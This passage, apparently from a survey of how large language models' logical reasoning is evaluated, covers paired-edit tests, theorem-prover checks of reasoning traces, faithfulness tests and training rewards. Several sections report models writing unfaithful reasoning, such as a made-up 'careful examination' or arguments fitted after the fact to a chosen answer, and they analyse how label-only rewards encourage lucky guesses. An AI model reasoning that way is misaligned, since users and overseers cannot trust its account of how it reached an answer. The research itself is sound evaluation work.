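| The conclusion | "Ben may enter the lab" becomes "Ben may enter the lab, or five times five equals one" | 33.8% |

GPT-5.2 answered 73.3% of the original versions correctly, but it answered both versions correctly in only 56.8% of the pairs. Its two answers differed in 26.8% of the pairs, and in the remaining 16.4% it gave the same wrong answer twice. Measuring only disagreement would miss those repeated mistakes, and a model that always answered Unknown would get a perfect score. Scoring both answers against the key solves part of this problem, but catching a model that ignores the premises also requires edits that change the correct answer.

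Some of the disagreements may come from errors in FOLIO rather than in the models. Zhou and colleagues edited FOLIO's formulas and had a language model translate them back into English. Brunello and colleagues found that many of the original formulas are wrong, and an edited question based on a wrong formula may have a different correct answer from the original English. Zhou and colleagues checked 360 disagreements and found only five false alarms, but they compared the new English with the edited formula, so their check could miss a mistake in the original formula.

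Nonsense words can also expose a hidden assumption. The published label for "James's favorite season is summer" is True, which is correct only if readers assume that James is a student. When *P* and *Q* replace "student" and "wants a long vacation", nothing suggests that assumption. A model that changes its answer from True to Unknown has corrected a mistake, but the test counts the change as inconsistent.

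*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) avoided these problems with a much simpler task. The premises describe people standing in a line, as in "Amy is in front of Bob", and the model must answer a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. The edited version shuffles the premises and reverses some of them, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy".

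With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly but got both versions right in 56.8% of the pairs. Shuffling alone changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Turning all the sentences around lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's by another 11.2.

Average accuracy can hide such changes. Across all the line lengths, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original versions and 72.0% on the edited ones, but it got exactly one of the two versions right in 32.9% of the pairs. Thatikonda and colleagues found the same thing on a smaller scale. After one edit that preserved the label, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on FOLIO went from 81.2% to 82.1%, but 16.2% of the edited items switched between right and wrong. Some switches may be random, and asking the identical question twice would show how many.

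The effect of nonsense words depended on which words they replaced. Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.1% when an invented word replaced a comparison such as "taller". When invented words replaced directions such as "in front of" and "behind", accuracy on the edited version was 54.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though the prompt explained how the two invented words were related.

Longer reasoning removed most of the inconsistency. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions in 79.2% of the pairs. At high reasoning effort, it did so in 99.4% and was almost always right. But in a separate test with 2,048 people, its accuracy at high effort was 94.0% on the original versions and 65.0% on the edited ones. Jiang and Zhai also presented the premises differently in that test, so the extra length may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy.

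When the versions differ in topic, accuracy on each topic is enough to set limits on the share of structures a model solved in every version. On the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode scored 77.9% on mathematics, so it solved at most 77.9% of the structures in all four topics. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rates on the four topics add up to 3.9%, so it solved at least 96.1% of the structures in all four, even if each error involved a different structure.

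### How a shortcut can still pass

A model can learn the pattern of the edits. If every family in its training data changes only whether someone has a guest pass, the model can learn to look for that sentence and ignore the rules. It would then still answer True if an edit removed the words "or a guest pass" from the rule about entering the lab. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyzed this effect mathematically. When training edits change only some of the features that determine the label, the model can learn to ignore the others. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* kept its edited questions out of the training data for a similar reason.

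Edits can also introduce new cues. In the family about Ben, the word "only" appears just in the False version. A model could get the whole family right without making any inferences by answering False if it sees "only", True if it sees "Ben has a guest pass", and Unknown otherwise. If the Unknown version always comes from deleting a premise, its shorter length is also a cue. A designer can weaken such cues by using several kinds of edit for each label and by adding a sentence that doesn't change the answer, like "Only engineers may use the printer", to some of the other versions.

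Even without any learned pattern, consistent right answers are evidence only about a model's behavior. Jiang and Zhai point out that their own test has a shortcut, because the question is always about the two people at the ends of the line and one premise is enough to answer it. If Amy is one of those two people and a premise puts her in front of Bob, she can't be at the back, so she must be at the front. A model that used this shortcut would give the right answer with 4 people or 1,024, in any order and with any names, without connecting two premises.

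## Checking the reasoning as well as the label

A model that used the shortcut in Jiang and Zhai's test would get every version right, but its written reasoning might expose the shortcut by mentioning only one premise. Most current models write a reasoning trace before they answer, so researchers can look past the label and ask:

- Is each written step valid?
- Do the steps together reach the answer?
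- Did the steps cause the answer, or would the model have given it anyway?

Suppose a model writes that Ana is an engineer and has a badge, and then answers that "Ana may enter the lab" is True. Both steps are valid, but the answer doesn't follow without the rule that badge holders may enter. Another model might choose True because the question resembles others whose answer was True, and then write a correct proof. A careful reader can spot the missing rule in the first case, but can't tell from the proof alone that the second model wrote it after choosing its answer.

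### Testing each step with a theorem prover

In 2025, Zheng, Li and colleagues built a system called MATP (Multi-step Automatic Theorem Proving) to check whether steps are valid and complete. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o translates the premises, the conclusion and the sentences of the trace into first-order logic. It does this in one pass, which makes it more likely to use the same symbol for the same property throughout.
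2. The theorem prover Vampire computes a label for the conclusion. If the formulas don't run, or if the label differs from the answer key, GPT-4o tries again, up to a limit of three attempts.
3. Vampire tests each step against the premises. A step is sound if the premises entail it. If they contradict it or leave it open, MATP records a flaw.
4. The program collects the sound steps, skipping any that follow from those it already has. Vampire then tests whether this collection settles the conclusion without any help from the premises. If so, the trace contains a complete path.

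A right answer can therefore come with four kinds of trace:

| Steps written before answering True to "Ana may enter the lab" | Any flawed step? | Complete path? |
|---|---|---|
| Every engineer has a badge. Ana is an engineer. Anyone with a badge may enter. | No | Yes |
| The same steps, plus "Ana has a guest pass." | Yes | Yes |
| Ana is an engineer. Ana has a badge. | No | No |
| Ana has a guest pass. | Yes | No |

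The check is lenient. The three steps in the top row only copy the premises, yet they pass because together they entail the conclusion. A trace containing only the sentence "Ana may enter the lab" would also pass under the published algorithm. A complete path therefore shows that the model wrote down enough to prove the answer, but not that it worked through the proof.

*LogicTrack* (2026) describes a stricter check that runs while the model is writing. Each step must state the context it uses, an explanation and a new conclusion. A solver tests whether the context and explanation entail that conclusion, and a separate judge assesses whether the explanation has any support. Later steps can then use the verified conclusion. Repeating the answer would no longer be enough to pass, but a single step from all the premises to the answer could still pass, because premises can entail a conclusion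 even when the intermediate steps are skipped.

### How well the check works

Zheng, Li and colleagues tested ten models, from GPT-3.5 to the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, on 1,083 problems. The problems came from ProofWriter, FOLIO and ProntoQA-OOD, a template-based collection in which every conclusion is True. The team left out all problems whose answer is Unknown, for which no trace could contain a complete path.

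They also deleted sentences containing expressions such as "possible", "contradict" and "not necessarily", to make the traces easier to translate. A model needs these to argue for Unknown, and it may need "contradict" for an ordinary proof by contradiction, so MATP could miss part of a valid argument even when the correct answer is True or False.

To measure how well MATP finds flaws, three of the researchers labeled the steps in 600 traces by hand. They compared MATP with two language models that they had prompted to judge the steps:

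| Checker | ProntoQA-OOD | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATP | 94.3% | 91.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 47.8% | 49.4% | 45.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 61.3% | 42.4% | 37.6% |

These percentages are macro F1 scores. For each of the three step labels, F1 combines how often the checker was right when it used the label with the share of steps that should have received the label and did. The macro score is the average of the three, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A few mistakes on rare flaws can lower it sharply, which may be why MATP scored only 52% on DeepSeek-R1's ProofWriter traces. The two judges often rejected valid steps that combined several premises, and confused contradicted steps with steps the premises left open.

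The judges did better at classifying whole traces. Zheng, Li and colleagues took correct ProntoQA-OOD proofs and introduced errors into some of them to produce 50 traces of each kind in the badge table. MATP classified 99% of the 200 correctly, DeepSeek-R1 90% and GPT-4o 81%. Inserted errors, such as the negation of a premise, are probably easier to detect than the mistakes models make by themselves.

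Models with similar accuracy differed widely in how often they reached right answers through flawed reasoning. More than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's responses on ProntoQA-OOD had a complete path and no flawed steps. Llama 3.1 8B was also highly accurate there, but its traces often lacked a complete path. In one ProofWriter problem, GPT-3.5 had to judge "Fiona is not big". It instead proved that Anne is big, and got the right label because both statements happened to be True.

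In the reverse case, GPT-4o correctly derived that a character called Bob is white but then gave the wrong final answer. Scoring only the label would give it no credit for a valid proof.

### Translation failures

On FOLIO's human-written English, MATP failed to analyze 31.9% of the traces, compared with about 1% on each of the other collections. Most failures came from the translation into logic. GPT-4o translated "a song recorded by the South Korean boy band BtoB 4u" into a formula that omitted that BtoB 4u is a boy band. In another problem, it used different symbols for "referee observer" in two sentences, so the prover couldn't connect them. It also treated "either … or" as allowing both options, although the prompt included examples of the difference between inclusive and exclusive "or".

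GPT-4o's formulas for individual FOLIO premises were logically equivalent to the published ones 88.3% of the time. If errors were independent, all five premises of a typical problem would match about 54% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be errors in FOLIO rather than in the translation, since Brunello and colleagues found many wrong formulas there. Showing GPT-4o its failed translation before another attempt didn't help. MATP failed on 118 of GPT-4o's 355 FOLIO traces with that feedback and on 116 without it.

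A translation that passes the check on the conclusion can still misrepresent a step. In one FOLIO problem, Charlie has a pet dog named Leo, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote that "a pet dog is a type of pet". The translation turned this into "every dog is a pet", which the premises don't establish, so MATP marked a sound step as flawed. Zheng, Li and colleagues found more traces with flawed steps on FOLIO for every model. They attribute part of the increase to mistakes by the checker and part to background knowledge missing from the premises.

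### Proofs that need no translation

Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoid translation by giving models problems in symbols and requiring proofs in a formal language. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, mostly uses NDL, a natural deduction language small enough to explain in a short prompt. In natural deduction, a proof moves from the premises to the conclusion by simple rules of inference, so a program can check every line. In ProofGrid's 15 tasks, models write proofs, check them, restore hidden parts or fill gaps. Most tasks use propositional logic, and some use equations.

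Such tests can separate models that look alike when only the final answer counts. These 2025 models scored almost the same on MATH 500, a collection of mathematics problems scored by their answers, but not on one of ProofGrid's simpler proof-writing tasks:

| Model | MATH 500 | Proof writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

The comparison doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 reached its mathematics answers by bad reasoning, because the two tests contain different problems. Writing a proof in an unfamiliar notation also requires skills that solving a problem in English doesn't. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's checker therefore ignores minor departures from the notation and reports the first substantive error. Its reports showed that leading models often planned a proof well and then made mistakes carrying it out.

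If a proof passes the checker, its steps are certain to be valid and to reach the conclusion, whereas a correct label may be a lucky guess. But this kind of proof-writing task covers only conclusions that have proofs, so equally strong evidence for Unknown would still require the pair of situations described earlier.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write an invalid step that they reject when shown the same inference separately. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem is to find the positive whole numbers *n* for which the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed, then mentioned a "careful examination of the constraints"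 and stated that there are no solutions for any *n* above 1. The final answer, *n* = 1, was right, but the trace contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model identified the step as obviously invalid.

These models could recognize the bad inference, so their mistakes didn't come only from ignorance of the rules. Arcuschin and colleagues found fewer such shortcuts in reasoning models than in ordinary models from the same developers. When they reran problems where they had confirmed a shortcut, 65% of the new responses contained one, compared with 18.8% in the original sample. Random slips would not recur so consistently, though the model may be unable to find a proof for some problems.

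### A right answer can mislead a checker

A model that rejects a bad step in isolation may accept it inside a solution that ends correctly. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this by damaging the reasoning in correct solutions to mathematics problems while keeping the right answer. For example, they deleted an essential step or replaced the argument with a circular one. Models then had to grade each solution, with full marks only for flawless reasoning.

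Models that solved at least 94.7% of the problems themselves were much worse at noticing the damage:

| Grader | Damaged solutions correctly marked as flawed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| People recruited online | 74.5% |

The comparison with people is rough because they graded an easier set of problems. They solved 80.8% of those problems, and their grading accuracy was only about six points lower. The grading standard was also debatable in places, because a grader may reasonably fill in a missing step. People were close to chance on solutions with an essential step removed.

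Still, models detected at least 97.4% of flawed solutions when the answer was also wrong. A researcher who uses a language model to check traces with correct labels is therefore relying on it where it is weakest. The label doesn't bias a theorem prover, as long as the translation is accurate. But MATP uses the answer key to select translations, so it isn't completely independent of the label.

### When a prover supplies the answer

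Some systems use a prover to answer the question itself. In LINC (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates the premises and conclusion into formal logic, and the theorem prover Prover9 returns True, False or Uncertain. LINC does this for ten translations and takes the most common result. Logic-LM, also from 2023, uses several formal languages, each with a suitable solver, and tries to correct its own translations.

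With GPT-4 as the translator, LINC scored 98.3% on a balanced sample of 360 ProofWriter questions, 26 points above GPT-4 reasoning step by step in English. GPT-4 gained little when it wrote the same kind of formulas and then judged the conclusion itself. LINC's prover did the deduction, so the right answers are evidence that GPT-4 could translate those sentences, not that it could reason from them.

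FOLIO's sentences were harder to translate. One premise described Heinrich Schmidt as a Nazi German politician. A translation turned this description into a single property, NaziGermanPolitician, with no connection to the separate property German. Prover9 therefore returned Uncertain for "Heinrich Schmidt was German", although this follows from the original premise.

The same kind of fault goes unnoticed on an open item, as it can in QMFOL's round-trip check. If a translation used two unconnected symbols for a badge, the prover would correctly return Unknown for "Ben may enter the lab", but it would also return Unknown if the English had stated that Ben has a badge. A system whose translations never connected any premises would score 100% on open items that require at least one inference to settle.

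LINC's results on 182 FOLIO items fit this pattern:

| | GPT-4 reasoning in English | GPT-4 with Prover9 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.3% | 72.5% |
| Share of all answers that were Uncertain | 41% | 57% |
| True and False answers that were right | 81% | 93% |
| Settled items answered correctly | 75% | 60% |

These figures imply that LINC got about 95% of the open items right, compared with about 76% for GPT-4 alone. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean that LINC is better at recognizing open questions, because it also answered Uncertain on roughly 35% of the settled items, and only about 61% of its Uncertain answers were right. If its translations lose connections as often on open items as on settled ones, about a third of its correct Uncertain answers came from formulas that couldn't have supported a proof even if the original premises had.

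LINC's True and False answers deserve more trust than its Unknown answers, because a faulty translation more often loses information than adds it. Reasoning in English has different weaknesses. In one trace, GPT-4 wrote that the premises contained no evidence that platypuses are reptiles, then answered False, although its reasoning supported Unknown. Prover9 can't make that mistake, because it returns False only if it can prove the negation. Of the 74 items that at least one method got wrong, both methods got only 21 wrong, and Olausson and colleagues judged 16 of those 21 to be ambiguous or incorrect.

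### Did the written steps cause the answer?

A model can write a valid and complete proof that did not produce its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes one way to check, which is to cut the trace off after each sentence and ask the model for its answer immediately. If the answer stops changing early, it was probably fixed before the model wrote the remaining sentences.

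If the model gives the same answer when its trace is cut short, it didn't need the missing sentences, but it may still have deduced the answer internally rather than guessed. For example, if the trace stops after "Ana is an engineer", a capable model can apply the two badge rules without writing them down.

Researchers can also insert a mistake into the reasoning. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) placed a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. For the badge problem, the inserted argument might be that Ana may not enter because she has no guest pass. If the written reasoning determines the answer, the model should either follow the argument to False or point out that a badge is enough. If it answers True without rejecting the argument or explaining its answer, the answer does not follow from the written reasoning.

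Han and colleagues call a model faithful on an item if it meets three conditions:

- Its original reasoning and answer agree, or it explains any change of position.
- The same holds after they insert the flawed argument.
- The insertion changes the position that the model's new reasoning supports, or its final answer.

The benchmark's results include only items where the inserted argument opposed the model's original position. Across 12 open models and seven kinds of task, the models failed at least one condition 49.7% of the time. On the logic items, which were all True or False, the average model was faithful 58.3% of the time, ranging from 8.6% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 88.6% for Qwen3-32B. Across all tasks, most failures came from unexplained changes of position after the insertion.

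A model that openly rejects the inserted mistake and returns to its original reasoning and answer is doing what a good reasoner should, but it fails the definition's last condition because the insertion changed nothing. A model can also score low by ignoring the inserted text and solving the problem afresh. The gpt-oss models often abandoned the inserted argument without explanation as soon as their own continuation began, but their new reasoning may well have caused their answers.

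The test is therefore better at finding answers that don't fit the preceding text than at measuring how much a model's normal reasoning matters. High accuracy didn't guarantee a high faithfulness score. After Han and colleagues allowed for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. In two model families, the faithfulness score fell by 10 and 14 points after reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded right answers.

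Arcuschin and colleagues looked for reasoning fitted to an answer without editing any traces. They asked 4,834 pairs of factual questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be Yes and the other No. They asked each question ten times and counted a pair as unfaithful if three things held:

- The model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one version than on the other.
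- Its answers to that type of question leaned toward Yes or No.
- The version it did worse on was the one where that leaning gave the wrong answer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered No both when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and when asked the reverse. The first No was correct, and the model reached it by comparing hemispheres. For the reverse question, it argued that "south of" doesn't meaningfully apply to places on different continents. Either argument might look like an honest attempt if read alone.

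The rate of such pairs ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. These rates are lower than in an earlier version of the study because Arcuschin and colleagues have since removed many ambiguous questions. A larger thinking budget slightly raised Claude's rate. It sometimes made up a reason for Yes or No, whereas with the small budget it sometimes declined to answer for lack of information.

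The reversed wording might have led a model to recall different facts and so give different answers. That can't explain every case, because in 18% of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, the two answers used the same facts but different arguments. A three-way logic test could further reduce the problem of differing recall, since it supplies all the premises and a researcher can reverse or negate the conclusion without changing them.

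### What internal activations can establish

Another source of evidence is a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from these numbers. If a probe can distinguish valid from invalid reasoning in examples it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information that separates the two.

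Sun and colleagues trained such a probe on solutions that a model had graded correctly, accepting the valid ones and rejecting the invalid ones. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the probe classified about 89% of new examples correctly. But when the model had accepted invalid reasoning that ended in a right answer, the probe was right less than half the time. A new probe whose training included such examples still did little better than chance on them.

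The researchers conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of validity. The original probe may have failed for a simpler reason. In its training examples, validity always matched the model's verdict, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict. It would then fail whenever the model accepted an invalid solution. The retrained probe's failure is harder to explain this way, but it shows only that a simple classifier couldn't find the information at that point in the text. It might be present elsewhere or in a more complicated form.

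Sun and colleagues found clearer evidence by intervening on models' activations. They took solutions that a model had wrongly approved and replaced the activations for the right answer with those for a wrong one, leaving the text unchanged. This reversed the verdict in 52% to 86% of cases across four models, so the right answer was helping to cause the mistaken approval. The experiment tested how models grade mathematics, so it doesn't show how they reach their own answers to logic questions.

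Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied deduction more directly in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. They looked for a circuit, a set of connected components that carries out a particular task, in five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They focused on attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. The models were given worked examples in the prompt, then solved problems made of facts and rules about letters.

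At each step of a trace, a model has to choose a fact, decide whether the rule needs another fact, and choose the rule. To find the heads behind each decision, Nguyen and colleagues made pairs of prompts that differed only in a fact or rule that affected it. They ran the model on the altered prompt, copied in the activations of selected heads from the original, and measured how far this restored the original choice:

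share restored = (*P* − *A*) / (*O* − *A*)

Here *O* is the strength of the model's preference for the original choice over the altered one when it reads the original prompt, *A* is that preference when it reads the altered prompt, and *P* is the preference after the copying. A result of 1 means the selected heads fully restored the preference, and 0 means they had no effect. For each decision, about 3% of the heads restored nearly all of the preference when the model chose a fact or rule, and roughly 60–85% of it when the model decided whether to add another fact.

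Switching off important heads for all three decisions, again about 3% of the total, reduced the accuracy of individual steps almost to zero. Microsoft's Phi-4 fell to 41.0% on ProofWriter and 35.0% on ProntoQA, close to what guessing would give. Switching off the same number of random heads did far less damage. The damaged models could still write traces with facts, rules and conclusions in the right places, but the logic was wrong. A trace that looks like a proof is therefore weak evidence of working deduction.

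These results show that the written steps depended on attention heads that read the facts and rules, and a memorized proof format would not require those heads. The same heads may also contribute to the final answer, so the results don't show that the answer depended on the written steps. Switching the heads off also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge, so they aren't used only for deduction. Setting a head's output to zero can also disrupt a model in other ways.

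A probe or circuit also can't show that an argument is valid. It can show what information a model contains or uses, but a model can use the right facts and still draw the wrong conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues' letter problems excluded questions that the facts and rules didn't settle, so their circuits don't cover the Unknown answers in three-way tests. Deciding to stop adding facts to a rule is different from deciding to stop looking for a proof, and these experiments don't identify which components, if any, establish that a search is complete.

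## How rewarding labels or proofs changes what models learn

What training rewards partly determines whether a model learns to finish searching for a proof or to stop and guess. In reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times, a program scores each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The simplest score for a True/False/Unknown question is 1 if the label matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't, so a lucky guess gets the same score as an answer reached by proof.

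### What a reward for the label encourages

Let *u* be the share of items that are open, and *d* the share of settled items for which the model finds a proof. The last two columns assume that *d* is 60%:

| What the model does | Expected reward | If 1/3 of items are open | If 1/10 are open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess among the three labels | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Always answer Unknown | *u* | 0.33 | 0.10 |
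| Search for a proof, and admit it if the search fails | (1 − *u*)*d* | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Search, and answer Unknown if the search fails | *u* + (1 − *u*)*d* | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Search, and guess True or False if the search fails | (1 − *u*)(1 + *d*)/2 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

This reward encourages deduction, because searching earns more than blind guessing. But after a failed search, giving any label earns more on average than admitting the failure. Unknown is the better guess if *u* is above (1 − *d*)/(3 − *d*), which is one in six here. Below that, True or False is better. The mix of labels in the training data could therefore be enough to push a model towards false Unknowns or unsupported answers of True or False.

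*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the same incentive to guess and an alternative reward, in which the model also states its confidence and loses points when that confidence doesn't match the result. If the penalty is the squared gap between confidence and result, a guess with a one-in-three chance of being right earns 0.11 on average when the model states 33% confidence, and −0.33 when it states 100%. This discourages overconfident guessing, but the model can still earn points without proving its answer.

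The systems described below build on a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model judges the statement "Ana may enter the lab" eight times. Two responses give valid proofs, three are lucky guesses of True, and three give the wrong label. If only the label is rewarded, the proofs and the lucky guesses all get an advantage of +0.77, and the wrong answers get −1.29.

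If all eight labels in a group are right, every advantage is zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* that the model learns nothing from such a group. A model that reliably reaches the right label through bad reasoning therefore gets no training signal to improve that reasoning.

### PRoSFI: a higher reward for checked steps

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, compared a reward based only on the label with one that also depends on the reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 ProverQA problems. The prompts gave each premise in English and as a formula.

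In the PRoSFI method, the model reasons in English and then lists its steps. Each step contains a new formula, the rule that produced it and the earlier statements it uses (at most four). A prover checks every step. A right answer gets a reward of 1.0 if all the steps pass and 0.3 if any fails. A wrong answer in the correct format gets 0.1, and anything else gets 0.

In the group of eight responses about Ana, the two proofs would now get an advantage of +1.68, the lucky guesses −0.28 and the wrong answers −0.84, so training would make the lucky guesses less likely even though their label is right. If the group instead had five lucky guesses, three wrong answers and no proof, each guess would get +0.77 again, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the smaller reward. PRoSFI can therefore discourage lucky guesses only on problems where the model sometimes writes a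 proof that passes.

The table gives results for ProverQA's hard items and for an extra set of 128 harder ones. A response counts as sound only if both its answer and its reasoning are right:

| Training | Hard: right | Hard: sound | Extra: right | Extra: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the label | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Reward for complete proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
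| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Before training, the model got 46.0% of the hard items right and 9.0% of its responses were sound, so about 20% of its right answers had sound reasoning. Training on labels doubled the number of right answers but raised that share only to 24%, while PRoSFI raised it to 82%.

The hard test has only 64 problems, each answered 16 times, so the small differences in accuracy mean little. The difference in soundness is much too large to be chance, and it also appeared in puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In puzzles with eight characters, training on labels gave 94.3% accuracy and 47.9% soundness, compared with 97.4% and 80.9% for PRoSFI.

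One unsound response established that a man called Alvaro faced adversity and either stayed motivated or pursued his goals, then concluded that he overcame the challenge. That might seem like common sense, but it doesn't follow from the premises.

The soundness figures come from a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which checked each response for errors. Chen, Zhou and Zhang reviewed 20 of its judgments by hand, ten for each kind of training. They agreed with all ten on the label-trained model but found GPT-OSS-120B slightly too strict on PRoSFI, where two responses had only minor faults, such as a wrong rule name.

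Only about four of those 20 responses passed the judge, so the check gives little evidence of how often the judge approves bad reasoning. Approving bad reasoning is the more worrying error, because Sun and colleagues found that models often miss flaws in solutions with right answers. Missed flaws would inflate all the soundness figures, but they could explain PRoSFI's lead only if the judge missed flaws far more often in its responses, perhaps because a neat list of steps looks more convincing.

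These results don't cover Unknown, because Chen, Zhou and Zhang removed every item with that label from training and testing. With only True and False left, a model trained on labels can learn to answer False whenever it fails to prove the conclusion. To earn PRoSFI's full reward, a model that answers False must prove the negation, but PRoSFI has no equivalent requirement for Unknown items.

### PROOF-R1: a separate score for each step

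PRoSFI gives the whole response one score, so a single bad step lowers the reward for all the good ones. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, introduced PROOF-R1, which scores each step separately. Its verifier makes four checks:

1. The step has the required format.
2. The statements it cites entail its conclusion, according to a satisfiability check by the solver Z3.
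3. The step correctly applies the rule it names.
4. The step adds something, so it isn't a repetition or a statement that is true whatever the premises.

A step scores 0 if it fails the first check, 0.1 if it fails the second, 0.3 if it passes both but fails the third or fourth, and 1 if it passes every check. Later steps can cite only the premises and conclusions that the verifier has accepted. If a model invents a guest pass for Ben, any step that relies on the pass fails too.

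PROOF-R1 also traces the final answer back through the steps it cites. Only those steps share the reward for a right answer, so a true but irrelevant statement receives none of that reward.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues measure the share of steps whose conclusions follow from the cited statements and the share that apply the named rule correctly. They also compare each proof's length with that of a reference proof. On ProverQA, with PROOF-R1, 96.6% of Qwen3-8B's steps were valid and 94.4% applied the rule correctly, compared with 95.1% and 89.3% for the best alternatives. Because these rates are per step, a five-step proof would apply every rule correctly only about 75% of the time if errors were independent.

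Training rewarded the model for passing the same checks that these measures use, so some improvement was to be expected. Three other provers gave the same rates as Z3 on the outputs of a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so a quirk of Z3 doesn't explain the improvement.

The comparison with PRoSFI is less reliable. Its code wasn't available, so Zhang, Mao and colleagues wrote their own version. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with that version answered at most 40% of ProverQA's hard items correctly, compared with 93% in the original study. The original training run processed about seven times as many problems, counting repeats, and used only True and False as answers. PRoSFI's lower score may therefore come from differences in the training or the task, not from the reward.

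To see whether the training carried over to problems written by people, Zhang, Mao and colleagues tested the ProverQA-trained models on 51 FOLIO problems, with three responses to each:

| Model | Right answers | Valid steps | Correct rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 88.9% | 64.5% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 90.9% | 82.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 49.7% | 69.0% | 15.0% |
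| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after training | 62.8% | 69.3% | 28.5% |

Even when training rewards the steps, a model can learn to give more right labels without producing more valid reasoning. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose by 13 points, but its share of valid steps barely changed. Qwen3-8B gave only three more right answers out of 153, though many more of its steps were valid.

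Some FOLIO proofs needed rules about "every" and "some" that were absent from the training data, but the prompt listed those rules and supplied the premises as formulas. The test therefore shows that the training helped with unfamiliar deductions, but it doesn't measure whether the training helped with translating English into logic.

PROOF-R1 also lacks a way to verify Unknown. Its definition of the task requires the premises to entail the right answer. "It is uncertain whether …" appears among the options, but Zhang, Mao and colleagues don't explain what would count as a proof of it. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5 chose this option before training, although the premises disproved the conclusion. It had derived the fact that settled an "either … or" statement but didn't use it. After training, the model combined the fact with the statement and answered correctly.

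### VeriLogic: three paths, two of them checked

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept all three labels. Its system makes a model write separate arguments, called paths, for the conclusion H, for ¬H and for Unknown. Each path includes a verdict on whether the premises support its label, and the model then gives a final answer. The paths for H and ¬H can include a formal proof, which Lean checks.

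The reward has two parts:

response reward = *a* · [answer right] + *f* · [format right]

path reward = *p* · [verdict right] + *v* · [Lean accepts the proof] + *c* · [verdict consistent]

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the letters are weights. A verdict is consistent if it fits both the final answer and the result of any proof check. The Unknown path has no *v* term. GRPO's formula turns both rewards into advantages. The response advantage applies to all the text, and each path's advantage applies only to that path's text.

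The path rewards for four possible responses are:

| Response | Path for H | Path for ¬H | Path for Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| True item: proves H and answers True | *p* + *v* + *c* | *p* + *c* | *p* + *c* |
| True item: answers True, but the proof fails | *p* | *p* + *c* | *p* + *c* |
| True item: finds no proof and answers Unknown | *c* | *p* + *c* | *c* |
| Open item: finds no proof and answers Unknown | *p* + *c* | *p* + *c* | *p* + *c* |

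The model's reasoning could be identical in the last two rows, and which response gets the higher reward would depend only on the answer key. A model can also get the full reward on an open item without giving any reason for its answer, because nothing checks the argument in the Unknown path.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues give no proof reward for Unknown items because "two unsuccessful proof attempts do not certify Unknown". Their training data had no proof check for Unknown items either. These items only had to be valid Lean code, while True and False items needed a proof that Lean accepted. A translation that loses a connection between two rules can therefore pass as Unknown, as it can in QMFOL's round-trip check.

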